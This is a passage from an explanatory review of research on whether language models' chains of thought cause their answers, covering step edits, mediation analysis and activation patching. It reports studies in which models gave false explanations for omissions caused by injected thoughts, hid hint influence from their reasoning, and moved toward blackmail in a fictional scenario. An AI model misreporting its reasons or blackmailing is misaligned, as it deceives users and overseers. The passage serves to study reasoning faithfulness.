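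Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and they acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning. Another model wrote the mistakes added to the reasoning. The researchers estimate that at least 80% were plausible, so a fair number of the edits may have changed nothing important.

Current reasoning models write much longer chains, and a single chain can contain both causal and decorative steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the answer at the end of every step. They found that models typically go through a series of provisional guesses before settling on a stable answer, often within a single step and well before the chain ends. Later steps do not change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with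 little effect on performance. Researchers who edited only the late steps would conclude that such a chain was decorative, even if an early step had decided the answer.

### Answering at once or continuing to reason

The effect of editing a step can depend on whether the model is allowed to write more before it answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example from school arithmetic. In the original step, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. In the edited step, she buys 7 more and has 12. A model that continues from the edited step can carry the edit forward and write that she now has 12 apples, ignore the edit and write that she has 8, or correct it by writing that the number in the problem is 3, not 7, and that the total is 8.

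The final answer is 8 whether the model ignores the edit or corrects it. A model that corrects the 7 has processed the edited step and compared it with the problem, while a model that writes 8 without comment may never have used the step. An experimenter who records only final answers would count both as signs that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, so the experimenter also needs to read the steps the model writes after the edit.

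Forcing the model to answer immediately after an edit prevents it from correcting the edit in writing. But if several calculations remain, the model has to do them without writing anything down, and it may fail even if it followed the edit. A wrong answer then shows only that the edit disrupted the model. To show that the model followed the edit, the experimenter needs to know which answer the edited step implies.

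Some experimenters edit one step and leave the later steps unchanged. If they change step 1 in the antibiotic chain to a latex allergy but step 3 still reads "That leaves azithromycin", the model can copy its answer from step 3. The model may have needed step 1 to write step 3 originally, but this test would not detect that.

### Measuring influence too weak to flip an answer

A flip is a crude signal. Suppose an edit to step 2 lowers the probability of azithromycin from 99% to 80%. The model's most likely answer is the same as before, yet the step clearly had some influence. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure this with the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

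$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here *q* is the question, *r* is the original chain, *a* is the answer the model gave after *r*, and *r*<sup>(i)</sup> is the chain with step *i* replaced. In the example, the score is ln(0.99/0.80), or about 0.21. A score of *s* means the edit made the original answer *e*<sup>s</sup> times less likely. The score is zero if the edit has no effect and negative if it makes the answer more likely.

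To replace a step, the researchers search about 350,000 arithmetic equations and encyclopaedic facts for one that is on a similar subject but has little to do with the step, and have the model rewrite it in the step's style. They calculate three versions of the score. In the main version, the model generates the later steps again. In the static version, the later steps stay as they were. In the truncation version, the researchers remove the step and everything after it. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after fine-tuning on correct answers alone.

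| Benchmark | Rest rewritten | Rest unchanged | Rest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On arithmetic, replacing one step made the original answer about 1.8 times less likely, while removing the rest of the chain made it about 32 times less likely. The model evidently needed to write out the calculation but could usually recover from one bad step. On the yes/no questions, removing the rest of the chain made the original answer only about 1.2 times less likely.

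One of these questions is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast kind of dance music, at a funeral. An untuned Qwen3-4B model wrote four sensible steps and answered yes, and each step scored 0.000. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on chains in which a replaced step had disrupted the reasoning. The fine-tuned model wrote three similar steps and gave the same answer, but each step scored about 3. This means that replacing any one of them made the answer roughly 20 times less likely.

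Across three models and three benchmarks, this training raised the main score by 48% to 1,722%. The static and truncation scores also rose, although the training did not target them. A higher score may not always be an improvement, because the training examples continue from an irrelevant step and so can teach a model to be misled by errors it would otherwise have corrected. When Swaroop and colleagues left correct answers out of the training, Qwen3-8B's main score on arithmetic rose to 3.14, but its accuracy was only 39%, compared with 90% for the model trained on answers alone. With the correct answers included, accuracy was 87%.

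The score is also hard to interpret because the test has no harmless edit for comparison. An irrelevant fact in the middle of a calculation may lower the answer's probability because it distracts the model, even if the original step contributed little. The truncation version avoids this problem because it adds no text.

### Tasks in which the steps determine the answer

Ordinary chains of reasoning rarely imply exactly one answer, so it can be hard to say what answer a model should give after a step is edited. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate steps.

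Grading with a rubric is the simplest case. Suppose a rubric has three items, worth 2, 3 and 5 points, and the model marks them true, false and true, so the correct grade is 7. The experimenter then changes the second mark to true and asks for the grade again. The grade should now be 10. A model that still outputs 7 has not used the edit. If it outputs 8, the edit had some effect, but the model did not follow the rubric.

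The researchers write *m* for the intermediate structure (here, the marked rubric), *y* for the model's answer and *C* for the rule that turns one into the other. Their first score, F<sub>ID</sub>, is the share of cases in which the model's answer fits its own structure before any edit:

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i) = y_i\big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The second score, F<sub>Strong</sub>, also requires the new answer, *y*\*, to fit the edited structure, *m*\*:

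$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(m_i^{*}) = y_i^{*}\big]$$

In the example, a model that first outputs 7 counts towards F<sub>ID</sub>, and it counts towards F<sub>Strong</sub> only if it then outputs 10 after the edit. If 90 grades out of 100 fit their rubrics at first and 60 of those also follow the edit, the scores are 0.90 and 0.60. The difference comes from the 30 grades that looked faithful before the edit but did not follow it.

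Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. After an edit, the models had to answer immediately, so they could not write a correction. The researchers used four benchmarks. In RiceChem, the model marks a rubric for a student's chemistry answer. In AVeriTeC, it answers yes/no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict. In TabFact, it writes a formal query that checks a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it traces the variables in a short program line by line and then states the output. The table gives averages over all twelve models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

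| Benchmark | F<sub>ID</sub> | F<sub>Strong</sub> | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 | 24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 | 24 |

The paper reports gaps of around 18 to 23 points on RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, which matches the averages without the largest model. On TabFact, the models' answers seldom fitted their own queries to begin with. Because the gap can never be larger than F<sub>ID</sub>, the small gap there is not evidence of faithfulness. One model had a gap of zero because its answers never fitted its queries.

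Larger models did better on the rubrics, where the four largest had gaps of 6 to 15 points, but worse on the program traces, where Qwen3-32B lost 42 points and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 58. A grader has to add up the rubric to get the grade, but a model that is good at code can work out a short program's output from the program itself, which is still in the prompt. Stronger models are better at this, so their answers depend less on the edited trace.

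Models also followed an edit more often when it introduced an error into a correct structure than when it corrected a faulty one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a model's decision by correcting its checklist. But part of the difference may arise because corrections were only possible on items the model had already got wrong, which are probably harder.

#### Giving the last step to a tool

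A model might accept the edited rubric but add it up wrongly. To remove this possibility, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies the rule. Each model only had to pass the edited structure to the tool, and the tool's output counted as the answer. In most cases the gap fell below 3 points. The exceptions included two small models on RiceChem, which still had gaps of 26 and 18 points.

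The paper concludes that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was difficulty with the calculation. For the program traces, however, it concludes that capable models had been bypassing the trace and that the tool stopped them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a model that has to copy the structure into a tool can't miscalculate the answer or substitute its own, so the gap would shrink in both cases. The tool is still a practical remedy for anyone who wants decisions to follow from an edited checklist. But it doesn't correct a wrong checklist, and average accuracy on TabFact was 28% with the tool and 49% without it.

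#### Instructions and preference training

The standard prompt included no warning that someone might have edited the structure. When a rubric contradicted the student's answer, a model could therefore reasonably rely on the answer. To address this, the researchers told the models to give the structure priority and, in the strongest version, to treat it as the ultimate truth. The effects were inconsistent. On AVeriTeC, F<sub>Strong</sub> rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen3-8B.

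They also trained two models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to give the preferred one. The preferred response followed the edited structure, and the other kept the original answer. Qwen3-8B's F<sub>Strong</sub> rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, its answers became more accurate (from 63% to 92%) and more consistent with its checklists (F<sub>ID</sub> rose from 0.72 to 0.93), but it was no more likely to follow an edit (F<sub>Strong</sub> slipped from 0.31 to 0.29).

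### Reasoning models and corrupted steps

Models with reasoning training usually get to continue after an edit, and they are good at repairing it. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine of them in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They started from chains that had led to correct answers on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They interrupted each chain at five points and made one of seven changes:

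- a correct step by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far
- random characters scattered through a step
- an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a false mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain about a different topic

The model then finished the chain eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five of the answers were correct.

Most models recovered from the edits nearly every time. In one chain about a two-digit number, the researchers inserted a passage on the abolition of slavery. The model wrote that the passage was about the Civil War while its problem was about a number, then resumed solving the problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps with some reasoning between them. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered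 least often.

Recovering from the inserted Wikipedia paragraph made chains 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model and not counting the paragraph itself. Models also expressed doubt more often just after an edit, with phrases such as "Wait" or "let me check", but the rate returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" after the edit helped most when an unrelated chain had interrupted the reasoning early on, where it raised the share of robust cases in the logic problems by about 20 percentage points.

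Paraphrasing, which was meant to be harmless, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it had made almost no difference in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, which fell from 15% of sentences to 7%, and that the models then continued in the same confident style and checked their work less. This explanation fits the results, and seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains after a paraphrase. But the paraphrase replaced everything the model had written so far, while the other edits changed a single step, so the amount of altered text may also have contributed.

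The models may have relied on the original steps despite these results, because the problem was still in the prompt and a model can correct a false step by deriving the right one again. The researchers also used only problems that all the models could solve, where a lost step is easiest to replace. When they had one model finish another's chain of reasoning, recovery depended mostly on which model finished. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of the problems when it took over from the smallest model. The smallest model recovered on 65.3% when continuing its own chains and 67.1% when continuing QwQ-32B's.

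### Injected thoughts

A model can correct a false step when the prompt contains enough information to show that the step is false. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking for lists with no single correct answer, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They chose 50 such requests, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that it should leave the item out. In the "extreme" version, the reason given was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. In the "plausible" version, the reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name.

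The table shows how often the item still appeared in the list, over 100 runs per request.

| Model | No inserted thought | Extreme thought | Plausible thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The experiment shows that a step in the chain can determine the answer, since one sentence could overturn an answer that the model otherwise gave more than 99% of the time. It doesn't show whether the model's own steps determined the answer before the edit, so it supports a narrower claim than Hao and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces are not merely decorative. Einstein might well have been on the list even if the model had written no chain. The inserted thought was also an instruction, which is probably harder to ignore than a wrong number.

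The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. After an extreme thought, DeepSeek-R1 gave the real reason 5.1% of the time, Qwen3-235B 17.9% and Qwen3-8B 1.0%. Otherwise, the models typically gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. After a plausible thought, they gave the real reason more often, at 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2% respectively.

Some of these rates may be too low. The paper says the follow-up question was asked only when the item was missing, but it counts 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every run with an inserted thought. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its runs with a plausible thought, so those runs had no omission to explain. If the count includes them, the model may have given the real reason in as many as 63% of the runs that omitted the item. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme thoughts only to about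 7%, so it would still repeat offensive reasons far less often than plausible ones.

In these runs, the chain contained the reason Einstein was missing from the list, but a user who saw only the list and asked about it would usually have received a false explanation. Tests of the chain and tests of later explanations can therefore give opposite results for the same answer.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

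A step is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if it leads to the answer without the other steps. A whole chain can also be necessary or sufficient. In the antibiotic example, step 3 is almost certainly sufficient because it names the drug, but this shows little about how the model chose the drug. The same is true of the last steps of most chains, which also state the answer.

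Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define both as probabilities. The sufficiency of a chain is the probability that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the correct one. The necessity of a step *s*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that a correct answer would have become wrong if a corrupted step had taken its place and the model had written the rest of the chain again:

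$$\mathrm{PN}(s_t) = P\big(A_{\mathrm{do}(s_{<t},\, \bar{s}_t,\, s'_{>t})} \neq y \,\big|\, A = y,\, S,\, q\big)$$

Here *q* is the question, *S* the original chain, *A* the model's answer and *y* the correct answer. The term "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter keeps the steps before *s*<sub>t</sub>, replaces *s*<sub>t</sub> with the corrupted step *s̄*<sub>t</sub>, and uses newly written steps *s*′ after it.

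To estimate how necessary each step is, Yu and colleagues generate several replacement chains and have a model judge whether each is sound. They then drop the steps that score below a threshold. On school arithmetic, one version of the method cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.3, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 95.8%. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it cut the average only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Models seem to write many unnecessary steps on easy problems but very few on hard ones.

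Necessity in this sense concerns what a correct solution requires. The definition counts only correct answers, so it excludes steps that led a model to a wrong answer, even though those steps can be just as much a cause of the answer. The replacement chains must also avoid restating the original step, even if the model would have restated it on its own.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, compare the model's new answer with its original one instead, whether or not it was correct. They delete one sentence at a time to measure necessity, and show one sentence at a time to measure sufficiency. For a chain of *n* steps with original answer *y*,

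$$\text{necessity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[y_{-i} \neq y\big], \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[y_{i\,\text{alone}} = y\big]$$

where *y*<sub>−i</sub> is the answer without step *i*. This requires no access to a model's probabilities or internal states, so they could test 16 models, including several that companies offer only as a service. The table shows five of them on two of the six tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, and school arithmetic.

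| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Arithmetic: necessity | Arithmetic: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the arithmetic problems with a chain of reasoning steps and 2% without one, yet deleting any single step almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern scaffolding. They distinguish it from genuine reasoning, where single steps matter, and from decoration, where the chain doesn't improve accuracy. A simple explanation would be that several steps contain overlapping information, so the model needs the chain but can do without any single step.

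They reject this kind of redundancy as an explanation for the models with the lowest scores. If a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, they argue, deleting a step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because whenever one fails the other still gives the answer. If steps 1 and 2 in the antibiotic chain both mentioned the allergy, the answer might change only when both were deleted. The doctor's note in the prompt also mentions the allergy. A chain with low necessity could therefore be either decorative or redundant.

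The high scores also need careful interpretation. O4-mini is a strong model that should be able to solve school arithmetic from the question alone, yet it almost never reached its original answer when it was given a single step. Some of its necessity may reflect a reaction to incomplete text. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their estimate would be biased if a model detected the deletion and compensated for it. They also attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning, but the evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. Grok-4's developer had not disclosed how it trained the model, so they classified its reasoning mode as lacking such training based on its behaviour in these tests.

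People are poor at predicting the results of a deletion test. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from reasoning chains by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and had the models regenerate a later sentence. They then showed 80 people the original chain and asked which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when deleted. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on a sentence, they were right only about 40% of the time.

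In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model restated these figures in its reasoning and later wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." It wrote the same thing without the restatement, but wrote something different without "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader who traced the argument by its content would therefore have picked the wrong sentence as the one that influenced the later sentence. The test covers only what the model writes next, and a different sentence can still lead to the same total.

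## Whether a fact acts through the steps or around them

Suppose the model's answer changes when an experimenter replaces the penicillin allergy in the doctor's note, and also when the experimenter restores the note and rewrites step 2. Neither test shows that the allergy affects the answer through step 2. In the first test, the model may have read the new allergy directly from the note. The second test shows that the answer depends on step 2, but not that step 2 depends on the allergy, because the model might write the same step for every patient with this infection. Even if step 2 does change with the note, the two tests don't show how much of the allergy's influence passes through it.

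Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for dividing an influence in this way. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) traces its definitions to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl took up in 2001. In an example from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), a birth-control pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which promote clots. The pill's direct effect is then harmful and its indirect effect is protective. A trial that only counted clots would measure the two effects combined.

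### Pairing each note with each chain

In the antibiotic example, the note is the cause, the answer is the outcome and the chain is the mediator, the variable between them. The experimenter runs the model on the original note and on the edited note, and keeps both chains. In two more runs, the model answers from one note paired with the other note's chain, once for each note.

Let *A*(*a*, *b*) be the probability of azithromycin when the prompt contains note *a* but the chain comes from note *b*:

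$$A(a, b) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid b)\; p_\theta(\text{azithromycin} \mid a, r)$$

The sum covers every chain *r* that the model could write, so in practice the experimenter samples many chains and averages. With *x* for the original note and *x*′ for the edited one, the three effects are

$$\text{total} = A(x', x') - A(x, x)$$

$$\text{direct} = A(x', x) - A(x, x)$$

$$\text{indirect} = A(x, x') - A(x, x)$$

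The direct effect is the change in the model's answer when the note is edited but the chain is still the one the model wrote for the original note. The indirect effect is the change when the note stays the same but the chain is replaced with the one the model wrote for the edited note. The table gives invented probabilities that each of two models answers azithromycin.

| Note | Chain | First model | Second model |
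|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Edited | Edited | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Edited | Original | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Original | Edited | 0.35 | 0.85 |

For the first model, the total effect is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70, the direct effect is 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15, and the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.90 = −0.55. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total, so nearly four fifths of the allergy's effect passes through the chain.

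Part of that indirect effect may come from the model copying the drug name that ends each chain. The experimenter can check this by removing the last step from both chains before swapping them.

This kind of analysis is much harder with people. As Pearl explains, it would require testing the same patients with and without a treatment, which is rarely possible. Health researchers therefore rely on assumptions, some of them disputed. An experimenter can run a model afresh on each version of the note and have it answer after any chain, so all four probabilities can be measured directly.

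### When the effects do not add up

For the second model, the direct and indirect effects are both −0.05, which add up to −0.10, but the total effect is still −0.70. This model avoids amoxicillin if a penicillin allergy appears in either the note or the chain, so changing one barely affects its answers while the other still mentions penicillin. This is redundancy again, now between the prompt and the chain. Conversely, if a model chose azithromycin only when both the note and the chain mentioned penicillin, either edit alone would change most of its answers, and the two effects would add up to more than the total.

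Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. Treatment without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the patient recovers with both. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect in linear models, where the effect of one change doesn't depend on whether the other has happened. Language models are not linear, so there is no reason to expect this of them.

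Some researchers define the indirect effect differently so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) measures it after the cause has changed, as *A*(*x*′, *x*′) − *A*(*x*′, *x*). For the second model, this gives an indirect effect of 0.20 − 0.85 = −0.65, which adds to the direct effect of −0.05 for a total of −0.70. But an experimenter could equally measure the direct effect after changing the chain, which would make the direct effect −0.65 and the indirect effect −0.05. The allergy's influence can therefore look almost entirely indirect or almost entirely direct, even though the four probabilities are the same. Reporting all four avoids this problem.

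### An early test on twelve models

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to twelve language models. They had GPT-4 write altered versions of questions and removed the poor ones by hand. For example, GPT-4 replaced Vulcan with Neptune in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", which changes the answer from no to yes because Poseidon and Neptune are the Greek and Roman gods of the sea. They measured each effect in percentage points of accuracy lost, so a positive number means the swap led to more wrong answers. The table shows the results for the two models that used their own chains.

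| Task | ChatGPT: indirect | ChatGPT: direct | GPT-4: indirect | GPT-4: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

ChatGPT's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 70% to 14% when it received the reasoning steps for a different problem, but it barely fell when only the problem changed. Its answers evidently followed the steps. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 60% after the same swap, because it often treated the new steps as wrong and wrote correct ones. Across tasks, GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received the steps for an altered question.

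Paul and colleagues conclude that language models do not reliably use their reasoning steps. GPT-4's results can be read that way, but it is reasonable for a model to disregard a chain about Neptune when the question is about Vulcan.

The paper also reports that the indirect effect shrinks as arithmetic problems get longer. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step problems and zero on seven-step ones. Paul and colleagues take this to mean that longer reasoning is less faithful. But models usually get fewer long problems right, which leaves less accuracy to lose, so at least some of the decline may come from the measure itself.

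### When the note and the chain contradict each other

GPT-4's corrections illustrate the main difficulty with mediation analysis. Two of the four runs combine a note about one allergy with a chain about another, which almost never happens in normal use. Suppose a model follows the note whenever the two disagree. It answers azithromycin with the original note and the edited chain, so the indirect effect looks small, and amoxicillin with the edited note and the original chain, so the direct effect looks large. But when the note and the chain agree, as they normally do, the model might take its answer entirely from the chain. The experiment would then have measured which text the model follows when the two conflict.

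Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found evidence that models change how they work when they encounter an edited step. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in stages. In one problem, they changed 511 to 611 in the step "511 + 30 = 541" and checked whether the model wrote 641. Over 256 problems, the model followed this kind of edit only 21.1% of the time, which would normally suggest that the step mattered little.

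They then repeated the test while controlling the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They recorded attention patterns from unedited addition problems and imposed them on the edited ones, so that the model would use the changed number as it would an ordinary one. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other edited problems, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention in place does not by itself explain the increase. The model apparently depends on this step in normal use but attends to it less when the number is wrong. This result comes from one step of a very simple task, and most of the other steps showed the pattern less clearly.

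The detection is often visible in the text too. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 73% of 60 hand-labelled chains and carried it through to the final sum in only 3%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also reports that checking behaviour learned in reasoning training suppressed the spread of inserted errors. Conflicts of this kind may therefore distort mediation results more for reasoning models than for the older models Paul and colleagues tested.

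A chain can also seem out of place without containing any error. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences the researchers wrote or took from other chains had little effect on the outcome. When the model itself generated a sentence with the same meaning at that point, the effect was much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely.

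Results from Paul and colleagues partly fit this pattern. When ChatGPT received chains written by GPT-4 instead of its own, its indirect effect fell from 15.3 to 2.6 points on the yes/no questions and from 21.1 to 4.6 on causal understanding, but hardly changed on arithmetic. Experimenters should therefore use chains from the model under test. Including a harmless mismatch for comparison also helps, such as pairing the original note with the chain for a note that differs only in the car's colour.

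### Hints that the chain never mentions

The contradiction disappears if the edited fact never appears in the chain. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) used hints that favoured a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor thought this option was correct. Another gave it as the answer in the question's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares, which also marked the correct options in the worked examples. They looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its chain. They could then move that chain to the prompt without the hint, and nothing in the text would show that it came from elsewhere.

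One question was whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury. Without the professor's hint, a model wrote that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back, and answered no. With the hint, it wrote that mercury has very low viscosity and would carry the coin along, and answered yes. The hint does not appear in the second chain, but it seems to have changed which facts the model stated.

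The main experiment covered three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B) and three sets of questions: ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, which both test school science, and StrategyQA. The direct and indirect effects were changes in the probability of the hinted answer, with the same definitions as above. With the professor's hint, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for every model on every set. The size of the indirect effect relative to the direct effect depended on the hint:

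| Hint | Larger effect |
|---|---|
| Professor | Direct for Gemma on both science sets; indirect for Llama 3 8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA; often similar otherwise |
| Metadata | Usually direct |
| Black squares | Usually indirect |

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata hint gives the answer away, so the model has little need for the chain of thought, while the subtler squares hint affects the answer through the reasoning. They take the results as evidence that a chain of thought can be part of how a hint changed the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint.

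The results for Llama 3 8B may rest on few cases, because the model often wrote an empty or broken chain when given a hint. In another of the paper's tests, only 16 of the model's 150 StrategyQA chains with the professor's hint were usable. The printed examples of hinted chains also end by naming the answer. If the chains in the mediation runs kept those endings, some of the indirect effect could come from the model copying the answer from the chain.

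The paper also concludes that chains can work by making the other options less likely, not only by making the hinted one more likely. In some cases the other options did lose more probability than the hinted answer gained. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so the difference must have gone to tokens that were not among the options. This shift may reflect the format of the model's reply more than its reasoning.

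Two larger models gave mixed results. For Llama 3.3 70B with the professor's hint, the indirect effect was again clearly different from zero on both sets of questions. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, it was clearly different from zero on StrategyQA, but every chain on OpenbookQA contained words related to the hint, so the researchers could not test the effect there. With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's indirect effect was negative, meaning its chains made the hinted answer less likely even though the model went on to choose it. The direct and indirect effects worked in opposite directions, as with Pearl's pill.

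#### Where in the chain the influence builds up

Macar and colleagues used a similar method to find out when a hint's influence enters the chain. They took 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint misled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and, for each question, one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain after every sentence, moved the part before the cut to the prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the chain instead of jumping at a single sentence or only at the end, so copying a stated conclusion can't explain all of the rise. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, which suggests that the hint made it less likely to reconsider.

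The choice of chains makes these curves harder to interpret. The researchers included a question if the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. If a hint raised that probability from 30% to 40%, about three quarters of the chains that reached the answer would probably have done so without the hint. Moving one of these chains to the other prompt would still make the answer more likely, but not because of the hint. Averaging over all the chains the model writes with the hint, as the formula for *A*(*a*, *b*) requires, avoids this problem.

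In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the test with the same model on medical questions. They added either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct, and used 20 chains of each kind that did not mention the addition. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through the chain with the fabricated claims, and 72% of the way through with the bare assertions. False evidence therefore seems to influence the reasoning from early on, while an asserted answer has its effect nearer the conclusion. They note that they had no comparison chains without misleading text, so part of the late rise may only reflect when the model normally settles on an answer.

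Chains that omit the edited fact are of little use when that fact is a penicillin allergy, because a model that reasons from the allergy will nearly always write it down. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) keeps the chain's text unchanged but replaces the model's internal states at the chain's tokens.

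## Changing the model's internal states and learned knowledge

Researchers call this kind of replacement activation patching. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. After the eighth layer, the numbers at the word "penicillin" represent the word and whatever the first eight layers have computed from the text before it. A researcher can save these numbers while running the model on the note with the penicillin allergy, then run it on the note with the latex allergy and overwrite the numbers at "latex" with the saved ones. If the answer changes from amoxicillin to azithromycin, the saved numbers contained enough information to change it.

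*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual form of activation patching, in which researchers save an internal state from a run that gives the correct answer and insert it into a run whose altered input leads to a wrong answer. In a chain of thought, one step extends over several tokens, so patching a single token may miss the role of a whole stretch of reasoning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) therefore patches every token the model generates and combines the results.

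Overwriting internal states can also break the computation. If accuracy drops after a patch, the patched tokens mattered in some way, but the model may not have used their content to produce the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues measured this drop and compared it with the drop from control patches. In a stricter test, researchers would predict what the new answer will be.

### Patches with a predicted answer

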